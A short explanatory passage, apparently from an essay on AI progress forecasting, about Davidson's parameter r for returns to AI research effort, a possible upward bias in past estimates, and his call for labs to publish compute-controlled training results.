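When *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency. The lab can then run more than twice as much AI research on the same chips, so the next doubling comes sooner. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Past estimates of *r* may be too high, because they include improvements that worked only because training runs were growing. Davidson thinks the correction is small, since labs probably measure their progress every few months and compute grows little in that time. The correction would still matter for a lab whose *r* was only just above 1.

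Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to check this. They would have to train a model with this year's algorithms and last year's amount of compute, then report the result. A lab with a scaling ladder already runs similar experiments.
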